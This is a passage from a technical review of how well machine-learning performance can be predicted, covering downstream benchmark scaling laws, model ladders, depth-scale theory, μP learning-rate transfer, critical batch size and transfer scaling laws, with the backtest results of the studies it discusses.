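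On another task, Hindsight Neglect, extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a decline in accuracy. The task is to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, in cases where luck made the outcome misleading. It came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and accuracy had fallen as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

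### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests pose a different problem, unrelated to answer length. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how scores are calculated from a model's probabilities. The usual procedure takes the probability the model gives to each listed option, rescales these to add up to one, and marks the question correct if the right option has the highest probability.

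The result therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but gets it wrong if one of them has 0.5 and the other two have 0.05 each. A scaling law for the right answer's probability would give the same prediction in both cases.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability is lost in scoring, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Rescaling that probability among the answer options reduced the share to about 40%, and switching to right-or-wrong accuracy lowered the correlations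 further. The Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore them, because it also depends on the wrong options.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. A shift of probability between two wrong options may or may not change the result on a question, depending on how close each option's probability was to that of the right one, so there is no reason for the effects to cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that probabilities on right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, which could help such a forecast, but for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

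### From compute to task loss to accuracy

Most forecasters settle for less detail. They predict a smooth quantity from compute and then convert it into a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give the most complete public account of this two-step method:

1. Train a "ladder" of small models. Theirs had 16, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each.
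2. Measure each model's task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes.
3. Fit the Chinchilla formula to the task loss.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts task loss into accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints from the same models.
5. Put the large model's size and data into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute needed to train both targets. The predictions extrapolated from the largest ladder run to about 80 times its compute for the smaller target and 200 times for the larger.

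| Benchmark | Predicted, 13B (%) | Measured, 13B (%) | Error, 13B (points) | Error, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.3 | 51.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 82.1 | 83.0 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 59.9 | 61.6 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 85.3 | 83.2 | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | +3.5 | +3.1 |
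| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.9 | 48.6 | −3.7 | −5.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.2 | 87.2 | −10.0 | −8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 52.7 | 63.8 | −11.1 | −10.4 |

The average error was 1.1 points on the first four benchmarks and 6.9 on the other four. The second group includes ARC-Easy, so the benchmarks that were harder to forecast were not necessarily harder to answer. The MMLU result is impressive because the best ladder model scored only about 35%, so predicting the same score for the larger model would have missed by about 16 points.

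Errors from the two steps can compound. On ARC-Challenge, the first formula overestimated the 13-billion-parameter model's loss by 9.4%. The second curve would have underestimated accuracy by 5.5% even with the true loss. Both errors lowered the forecast, which ended up 17.5% too low.

Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to tell in advance which benchmarks' forecasts would be unreliable. They measured how much the task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model, and found a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step across ten benchmarks. The correlation falls to about 0.33 without Winogrande, which they had already dropped from the main results because ladder scores on it didn't rise steadily.

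The study is a backtest, and the researchers made at least one choice after seeing the targets' scores. Replacing task loss with the loss on general web text lowered the average relative error over the eight benchmarks from 5.9% to 3.0% for the smaller target and from 6.1% to 5.4% for the larger. They kept task loss because it predicted MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most, more accurately. The MMLU error of well under a point therefore probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, and new forecasts made the same way are likely to have somewhat larger errors.

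Marin used a similar method to forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (a set of grade-school maths problems). Its scaling law predicts the log-probability of each option on multiple-choice tests and the loss per byte on tests where the model writes an answer. An S-shaped curve then converts these predictions into scores. Marin fitted that curve to other developers' models because Delphi models score near chance until they are trained with about 10²¹ operations. That is several times more than Marin used in the runs behind its loss forecast.

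Using other models makes it possible to forecast benchmark scores where Delphi's own small runs would give no useful signal, but it assumes that a given log-probability corresponds to the same score in models trained on different data. Marin's description of the largest model gives no error figure for the benchmark forecasts.

### Predicting accuracy directly

A shorter route skips the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy Q straight to compute:

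$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

This law resembles OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of the average of the logarithms. For multiple-choice tests, the Apple team first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times more.

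Over twelve benchmarks the average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two-step methods had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to compounding, which also made the ladder's ARC-Challenge forecast inaccurate.

That comparison extrapolates by a factor of only 6.7, against 80 and 200 for the ladder, so it doesn't establish which method is better for a long extrapolation. The direct law also needs small models that already score above chance, and the researchers dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above it. Among the smallest models in the ladder or the Delphi suite, that rule would leave few runs to fit on some benchmarks, while task loss would still be useful for prediction.

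Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on only 18 of them (39%) did accuracy improve smoothly enough to fit a simple scaling law as pretraining loss fell. On the others, accuracy fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to read or showed no trend.

The title of the earlier study, *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. The study forecast an average over 17 of the tasks, chosen because at least one small model beat chance on each by 10 points. Using a twentieth of the compute needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it predicted that model's average error rate to within 0.05% of the actual value. The same forecast was off by 26% on HellaSwag and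 14% on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, but errors in opposite directions largely cancelled in the average.

Some of that precision was luck, since the error on the average rose to 10.6% when Gadre and colleagues removed the largest model from the fit. An average is also of limited use for predicting one particular skill.

Several differences in setting explain why the Apple team found regular curves where Lourie and colleagues mostly did not:

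- **Tasks.** The Apple team used twelve popular benchmarks and discarded near-chance runs. The 46 tasks include many on which small models are barely better than guessing.
- **Models.** The largest Apple runs used about six times as much compute as the largest model in the earlier study.
- **Training.** The main Apple fits hold the data mixture and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. The earlier study trained on three datasets, with widely varying ratios.
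- **Question.** The Apple team measured how far a forecast missed. Lourie, Hu and Cho judged whether a curve had a regular shape, which is a stricter demand on noisy tasks and says less about the size of the error.

Small changes in setup can matter a lot. CommonsenseQA results rose and fell irregularly in the data from Gadre's team but followed a clean curve for another group's models, which were tested with more answer choices per question. The text used to measure loss can also change the result. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one dataset appeared to improve faster when the researchers measured loss on web text, but models trained on another did when the researchers used computer code.

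The choice of training data seems to be the most important of these conditions. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have much the same abilities, even across sizes and architectures, as long as their training data is the same. When the Apple team trained on web text alone, the curves for general questions still held, but scores on code and maths stayed near chance.

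### When the model has to write the answer

None of the 46 tasks requires a freely written solution, which is what people mostly want from a model. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) ran backtests on tasks that do, using Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They sampled many attempts at 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems, and measured pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

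They fitted the negative log of that score as a function of compute, with a floor added, and tried to predict the score of the model that used the most compute. On GSM8K, the forecasts became useful only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. For k = 10,000, the fit needed models within about one and a half orders of magnitude. When the fit used only smaller models, the fitted constants were unstable and the errors grew.

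Even inside that range, the error for one attempt was about 10% of the negative log of the pass rate, which can mean a much larger error in the pass rate itself. If the true pass rate is 2%, its negative log is 3.9, and a 10% error puts the forecast between about 1.4% and 3.0%. The Delphi loss forecast was far more accurate, even though it extrapolated further.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the score from the probability a model assigns to a written reference solution. The constants of this law barely changed when they fitted it to models trained with up to five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. But its forecasts were only about as accurate as those of the other laws, and it requires the target model's reference probability as an input, which would itself have to be forecast if the model hadn't been trained yet.

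### Pooling public models

Because training a ladder is expensive, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used models that developers had already published. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), they built a scaling law from 77 public base models in 21 families. They replaced compute with a measure of general ability, because some families get much more out of their compute than others and a law based on compute alone works badly across such a mixture.

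"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" found three weighted combinations of models' scores on eight standard benchmarks that accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first combination alone accounted for nearly 80%, and within each model family it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. An S-shaped curve then relates the three combinations to a model's score on another, harder task.

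Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, fitting it to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. The typical error was about 6 points on unscrambling words (against 11 for a law based on compute), 6 on questions in Persian (against 14), 10 on two-digit multiplication (against 35) and 11 on three-digit subtraction (against 25). With dozens of models plotted, the sudden jumps became steep but continuous curves. Such a curve can easily look like a break when the plot has only five models spread over many orders of magnitude.

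Ruan and colleagues also made one of the few dated forecasts of benchmark scores. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later. By 1 September, 20 new models had appeared, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which was much larger than any model used in the fit. Ruan and colleagues report that the curves accurately predicted the new models' scores.

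The formula still needs a new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so it can predict the model's score on one test from its scores on others, but it can't predict how a model will perform before anyone trains it. The same limit applies to the results on agents, which are models that act over many steps. The method used weaker models' standard scores to predict GPT-4's success rate on one collection of agent tasks to within about 6 points, but it also needed GPT-4's own standard scores.

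Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, removed this limit by forecasting from the date. They extended the trend in the best models' Elo ratings, which come from people comparing pairs of chatbot answers, and converted the predicted rating into a benchmark score. In backtests on 38 models, the typical error was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 when predicting scores directly from the date.

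Early in 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. They predicted that the best agents would reach 87% and that a simple agent without special tuning would reach 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high, well within the error of the backtests. The forecast for the simple agent was much too low. On the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal agent, the best models had passed 70% by the end of 2025. That agent wasn't identical to the forecasters' own, but the gap is large. They had warned that their forecasts didn't account for models that reason at length before answering, which probably need less help from the software around them.

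### Forecasting the rest of a run

Once a run has started, its early scores can help predict its later ones. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on 144 public training runs to make such predictions. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points. S-shaped laws that predict accuracy from loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss.

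The network also receives the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 tokens of text, detail that an average loss would hide. On the ten main benchmarks, however, a version with no information about loss achieved about four fifths of the improvement over the S-shaped laws. Most of the gain therefore came from the record of the run's accuracy so far. The network's 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the outcomes, so they were only slightly too narrow.

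Reinforcement learning, which now follows pretraining in most leading models, needs its own curves. In this stage a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the question in 2025. They fitted the pass rate R on held-out problems with

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

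Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, B sets how steeply the curve rises, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and extended it to 45,000. The pass rates in both runs closely followed the extended curves.

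These extensions cover factors of 2 and 2.8, much less than the pretraining forecasts, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The curves still helped in choosing between training methods. Some changes raised the ceiling while others only made the model approach it faster, so a method that leads early in a run can end with a lower score.

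## Predicting which training settings work at larger sizes

The largest training runs cost too much to repeat with different settings, so developers have to predict good settings from theory and small experiments. Researchers have tested three novel predictions of this kind in detail: how many layers a network can have before training fails, how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider, and how large a batch is worth using.

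### How deep a network can be

If each layer of a network slightly weakens the difference between two inputs, then after enough layers all inputs look alike and the network can't learn to tell them apart. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) used the random weights a network starts with to calculate the depth at which this happens.

In the networks they studied, each unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. The initial weights are random numbers with variance σ_w²/n, where n is the width (the number of units in a layer), and the biases have variance σ_b². In a very wide layer each sum has many independent random terms, so it follows a bell curve, and a single variance q describes it. The variance in layer l follows from that in the layer before:

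$$q_l = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_{l-1}}\,z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2$$

Here z is a standard normal random number and 𝔼 is an average over it. For a bounded function such as the S-shaped tanh, q settles at a fixed value q*. The fate of two nearly identical inputs then depends on

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big]$$

which is the factor by which each layer multiplies the squared difference between them. If χ is below 1, differences fade until all inputs look the same. If it is above 1, tiny differences grow until similar inputs look unrelated. The same factor acts on the gradient, the set of slopes that training uses to update the parameters, as it travels back through the layers. Gradients vanish when χ is below 1 and explode when it is above 1.

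In both cases the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value as e^(−l/ξ), where ξ is the depth scale. When χ is below 1, ξ equals −1/ln χ. A χ of 0.9 gives a depth scale of about 9.5 layers, and 0.99 gives about 99.5. When χ is exactly 1, the depth scale is infinite, so a network of any depth should be trainable.

Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with σ_w² between 1 and 4. Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, which is 57 layers when χ is 0.9. This depth limit followed the same curve on both datasets, with two optimizers and with different lengths of training. The shape of the curve came from the theory, but the researchers read the factor of 6 off their plots and could not explain it.

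They made a riskier prediction about dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Their calculation implies that even a tiny amount of dropout makes the depth scale finite for every choice of weights, because two copies of the same input lose different units and never stay perfectly correlated. In the experiments, switching off 1% of units limited trainable depth to about 100 layers. *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) later described this limit more precisely.

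In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), Xiao, Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. They derived the same main depth scale and trained networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST. The 6ξ line again marked the boundary between networks that trained and those that didn't. This was a better test than the first because the factor of 6 had been set before these experiments.

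They then found that setting χ to 1 was not enough for much deeper networks. A 4,000-layer network with ordinary random weights was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after about 60 passes through the data. Setting χ to 1 keeps signals steady only on average. Some directions still stretch while others shrink, and the imbalance compounds with each layer. Xiao and colleagues replaced the random weights with orthogonal ones, which preserve the length of every signal, and the network reached 95% after about 7 passes.

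Spatial detail still faded with depth, which hurt accuracy on new images, so they put all the initial weight at the centre of each filter. With that change, networks of 10,000 layers learned in as few passes through the training data as networks of 1,250. The networks reached 99% accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10 without residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) or batch normalization, the two techniques that had made very deep networks trainable until then.

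The extra depth did little for test accuracy, which levelled off after tens or hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, partly because it skipped an early step that shrank the images. The theory predicted whether a network could learn its training data, but not how well it would do on new images.

The 2016 theory was also less useful for the networks people were building. It did not cover ReLU, a popular activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and is unbounded for positive ones. *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* (2019) examined ReLU networks and noted that, near the critical setting, a single input's signal survives to greater depths than most modern networks have. The correlation between inputs degrades at much shallower depths and can still limit training.

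### How the learning rate should change with width

The second prediction also comes from a limit argument. A unit in a hidden layer of width n computes the sum

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,y_j$$

where the y_j are the outputs of the previous layer. At the start the weights have a typical size of 1/√n and random signs, so most terms cancel and z has the same typical size at any width.

Training changes this. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each slope by its recent typical size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step. Adam computes these moves from the data, so their signs tend to match those of the y_j. The n terms then add up instead of cancelling:

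$$\Delta z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta w_j\,y_j \approx \eta\, n$$

To keep Δz the same at every width n, the learning rate η has to shrink as 1/n. If a step changes z by 0.25 at a width of 256, a step with the same learning rate would change it by 4 at a width of 4,096.

The embedding needs a different rule because, for any given token, each unit receives a single weight, so its output changes by about η at any width. If the whole network uses one learning rate, then as width grows, either the later layers become unstable or the embedding barely learns.

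In the output layer, the initial weights matter too. Training changes the y_j that this layer receives, and those changes can line up with its initial weights. If the weights have a typical size of 1/√n, the n aligned terms add up to √n, which grows with width. Weights of size 1/n keep the sum constant. For Adam, the full rule is:

| Part of the network | Initial variance of weights | Learning rate |
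|---|---|---|
| Embedding and biases | Same at every width | Same at every width |
| Hidden layers | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n |
| Output layer | Proportional to 1/n² | Proportional to 1/n |

Researchers call this the maximal update parameterization, or μP, because every layer changes as much as it can without becoming unstable. Another stable rescaling leads to the neural tangent kernel, a limit in which the network's internal features stay fixed during training. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived μP for plain gradient descent in 2021. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) extended it to Adam and predicted that settings tuned on a narrow network would also be close to the best for a wide one.

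In a simple network trained on CIFAR-10, as width grew from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten under the standard scheme but stayed the same under μP.

In the largest test, the researchers searched at random for good settings on a model with about 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then copied them to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a width of 4,096. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and its benchmark scores were comparable to those of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

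The researchers disclosed two flaws in the comparison. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention (the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens). They also trained the new model with 32-bit numbers, because it kept diverging with the 16-bit numbers used in the rerun. Some of the 0.05 improvement may come from these differences. No one searched for settings at full size, so the test shows that the copied settings were good, but not how close they were to the best.

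A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation gives cleaner evidence. The researchers compared tuning a 40-million-parameter model directly with tuning a version a quarter as wide and copying its best settings to the full model, using the same total compute for both. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, was 35.33 with copied settings and 35.00 with direct tuning. The gap was wider at the lower quartile, 35.27 against 33.62, so copying was also more reliable. When they copied settings without the μP rescaling, training diverged.

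#### Other schemes also transfer

In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that settings transferred across width in all four schemes they tested, once each type of layer had its own rule for the learning rate. This contradicts the argument in *Tensor Programs V* that μP should be the only scheme whose settings transfer. They trained tens of thousands of transformers with three optimizers and 14 widths, and the models ranged from 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters.

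The best result with Adam came from the standard scheme, with a constant learning rate for the embedding and a rate proportional to 1/n for the hidden and output layers. These are the μP learning rates from the table, without μP's smaller initial output weights. The layer-by-layer learning rates therefore seem to matter more than the rest of μP.

Everett and colleagues also tested the main assumption behind the 1/n rule, that the terms in the sum line up. They measured alignment between weights and activations on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means complete. Alignment started at 0.5 and changed throughout training. It never exceeded 0.8 in the hidden layers they examined, but it passed 0.9 in μP's output layer. If the terms were independent, the right rule would be 1/√n, so partial alignment implies a rule between 1/√n and 1/n. The 1/n rule still worked well, although its assumption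 was only partly true.

A scheme can also keep the best learning rate steady and still give a worse model. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) therefore requires both that the best rate can be extrapolated reliably and that the scheme loses no performance at large widths. One of its measures is the gap between a scheme's estimated loss at infinite width and the lowest such loss among the schemes compared.

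Transfer is useful only because the best settings stabilise at much smaller widths than the loss does. If the small network were wide enough to behave exactly like an infinitely wide one, a larger network would do no better and nobody would need to train it. The limit argument doesn't explain why the settings stabilise first, and *Tensor Programs V* gave no other explanation. Simon and colleagues point to work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that the best settings depend on a few properties of the network that stabilise quickly as it widens. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) notes that the original case for μP's uniqueness was informal.

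#### Depth, weight decay and training length

The width rule does not cover depth. *Tensor Programs V* found that the learning rate carried over to deeper transformers of one common design, but not to deeper ones of a design that places normalization differently. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) applied the same kind of reasoning to the number of layers, L. A residual network adds up the outputs of its layers, and a sum of L independent terms grows as √L, so the researchers multiplied each layer's contribution by 1/√L. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate then stayed the same as width and depth changed.

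Weight decay is harder to predict. *Tensor Programs V* listed it among the settings that do not transfer, because the right amount depends on the amount of data as well as the model's size. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) included weight decay in a wider search that also gave each part of the network its own learning rate, initial weight size and Adam constants. The search started from learning rates found on a 50-million-parameter model trained on 1.6 billion tokens, and the researchers applied the method to a 1-billion-parameter model with a compute-optimal amount of data. They report that the advantage of tuning each part separately persists as models grow.

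Training length also complicates these predictions because larger models usually train for longer. Everett and colleagues ran their main tests for 50,000 steps at every size and without weight decay. Their additional runs suggest that, at compute-optimal lengths, the learning rate should fall faster with width than it does under the rule. Marin's Delphi recipe handles this with its separate correction for training length.

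### How large a batch is worth using

At each step, training averages the gradient over a batch of examples. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so training can finish in fewer steps, and developers can spread the work over more chips. Beyond some size, the gradient is accurate enough and extra examples waste compute. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to predict that size from a measurement of gradient noise.

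They approximated the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic, which makes this a solvable model. Let G be the true gradient, H the matrix of curvatures and Σ the covariance of the gradients from single examples. After a step of size ε with batch size B, the expected loss is

$$L - \varepsilon\,|G|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\left(G^{\top}HG + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Choosing the best ε gives an improvement of

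$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^{\top}HG}$$

A batch the size of the gradient noise scale, B_noise, achieves half the largest possible improvement per step. Doubling a batch that is a tenth of B_noise nearly doubles the improvement, from 9% to 17% of the maximum. Doubling a batch that is ten times B_noise raises the improvement only from 91% to 95%.

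Computing curvatures for a large network is expensive. If the curvature is the same in every direction, H cancels and leaves a much cheaper formula:

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

McCandlish and colleagues called this assumption unrealistic but used the formula for most of their tests. They compared the formula's results with the critical batch size, which they measured by training with many batch sizes. At the critical size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

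The tests covered image classification, image generation, language modelling, Atari games and the strategy game Dota. Critical batch sizes ranged from 20 for a small image model to more than 10 million for five-a-side Dota, and the noise scale usually gave the right order of magnitude. By comparison, the best single guess for all tasks, about 14,000, would have been off by a factor of 700 at both ends of that range.

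However, the noise scale was much too low for two image-generating models and too high for MNIST. For five-a-side Dota, the team lacked the resources for the full set of runs, so it took the batch size already in use as a lower bound on the critical batch size. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size well for the language model, which was a single-layer network of an older type.

OpenAI cited the noise scale in its report on GPT-3, but later direct measurements on transformers did not support using it to set batch sizes. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size as the size at which training takes 20% more steps than it would if steps fell in proportion to batch size. (In the 2018 model, a batch with 20% overhead is a fifth of the critical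 size.) The critical batch size rose as the 0.47 power of model size when model and data grew together, but only as the 0.087 power when the amount of data stayed fixed. In that case, a model ten times larger could use a batch only about 22% larger.

The useful batch size therefore depends much more on the amount of data than on the size of the model. Zhang and colleagues explain this with the same limit that underlies μP. They argue that once a network is wide enough, making it wider hardly changes how it trains, so the useful batch size stops growing.

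*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) set batch sizes with a formula from Zhang and colleagues' measurements. The formula gives a batch size of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run of D tokens, which the paper reduced by 20% for safety. Before that reduction, the batch size is about 390,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion.

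In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the noise scale with direct measurements of the critical batch size in two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained copies of saved checkpoints with different batch sizes for 2 billion more tokens, and looked for the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches. In both models the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and in the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

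The 0.01 tolerance is generous late in training. By Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla constants, 2 billion more tokens after the first 300 billion lower the loss by only about 0.0005, so a wasteful batch size could pass the test. But two other results suggest that the measured limit is roughly right. For a run of 600 billion tokens, OLMo's planned length, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 8 million tokens per batch, within about a factor of two of the measured one. Merrill and colleagues also retrained the 1-billion-parameter model, starting with a small batch size and doubling it as the measured limit rose. This run took 43% fewer steps than the original and ended with a slightly lower loss.

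The noise scale probably failed on these models because its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while language models train with Adam, and because the simplified formula also assumes equal curvature in every direction. The critical batch size does grow during training and depends little on model size, as was predicted qualitatively in 2018. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the simplified noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimator. It adds that even a correct critical batch size does not determine how much to raise Adam's learning rate when the batch grows.

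## Predicting how much pretraining helps on a new task

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on data from the new task instead of training one from scratch. Before fine-tuning, they would like to know how well the model will do, or which of several models will do best. A wrong guess is expensive. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) notes that large fine-tuning budgets often produce only small gains, or even a worse model.

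Researchers call the reuse of earlier learning on a new task "transfer", which is unrelated to the transfer of learning rates between network sizes. They have tried to express the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data, to rank models using scores that take little compute to calculate, and to forecast performance after fine-tuning. Nearly all the evidence comes from backtests or from curves fitted to finished runs, and none of it is a dated forecast.

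### Pretraining measured as extra data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some transformers only on Python code and others on ordinary text first and then on Python. They then worked out how much more Python a model without pretraining would need to reach the same loss as a pretrained model of the same size. This amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. When fine-tuning data were scarce, it followed a power law:

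$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters outside the embedding. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, N^0.38 is about 774 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.7, so D_T is 19,000 × 774 × 9.7, or roughly 142 million characters. The formula implies that pretraining was worth about 470 times as much Python as the model saw in fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues estimated a ratio of about 1,000 for the same case from their measured curves, so the formula can be off by a factor of two even within the range it was fitted to.

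Because β is about twice α, making the model ten times larger increases transfer about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data. The researchers also tried pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in languages other than Python, which left β unchanged, raised k to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096. They had guessed beforehand that adding code would increase the effective data more than tenfold when a model sees only a few examples. For a model the size of GPT-3 given 300 characters of Python, the fitted laws imply an increase of about sevenfold.

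The benefit of pretraining on ordinary text might have come from Python already in that text. Without any fine-tuning, the larger text-trained models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much Python to the text. If the text had already contained the same amount, the effective data should have doubled. It increased by a factor of 4.5, so the text must have contained much less than 0.3% Python, and most of the benefit was real transfer.

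The law holds only in the low-data regime. The researchers estimated how much Python a model of each size needs to get within 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited data, and they set the regime's upper limit at a tenth of that amount. Above that limit the fit breaks down, and pretraining can even hurt. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", as if pretraining had made the parameters too rigid to adapt. However, they did little to tune their fine-tuning setup, and larger models might behave differently.

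*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports a related problem in several language models of different sizes and designs, which became harder to fine-tune after very long pretraining. Its theoretical analysis implies that the damage is worst when the new task is unlike the pretraining data. Hernandez and colleagues' law cannot predict this problem because it has no term for the amount of pretraining.

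*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds such a term. With p for the amount of pretraining and f for the amount of fine-tuning data, its law for the loss on the new task is

$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

G is the "transfer gap", the part of the loss that more fine-tuning data can remove but more pretraining cannot. In this formula, more pretraining never raises the loss, so the formula cannot describe overtraining either.

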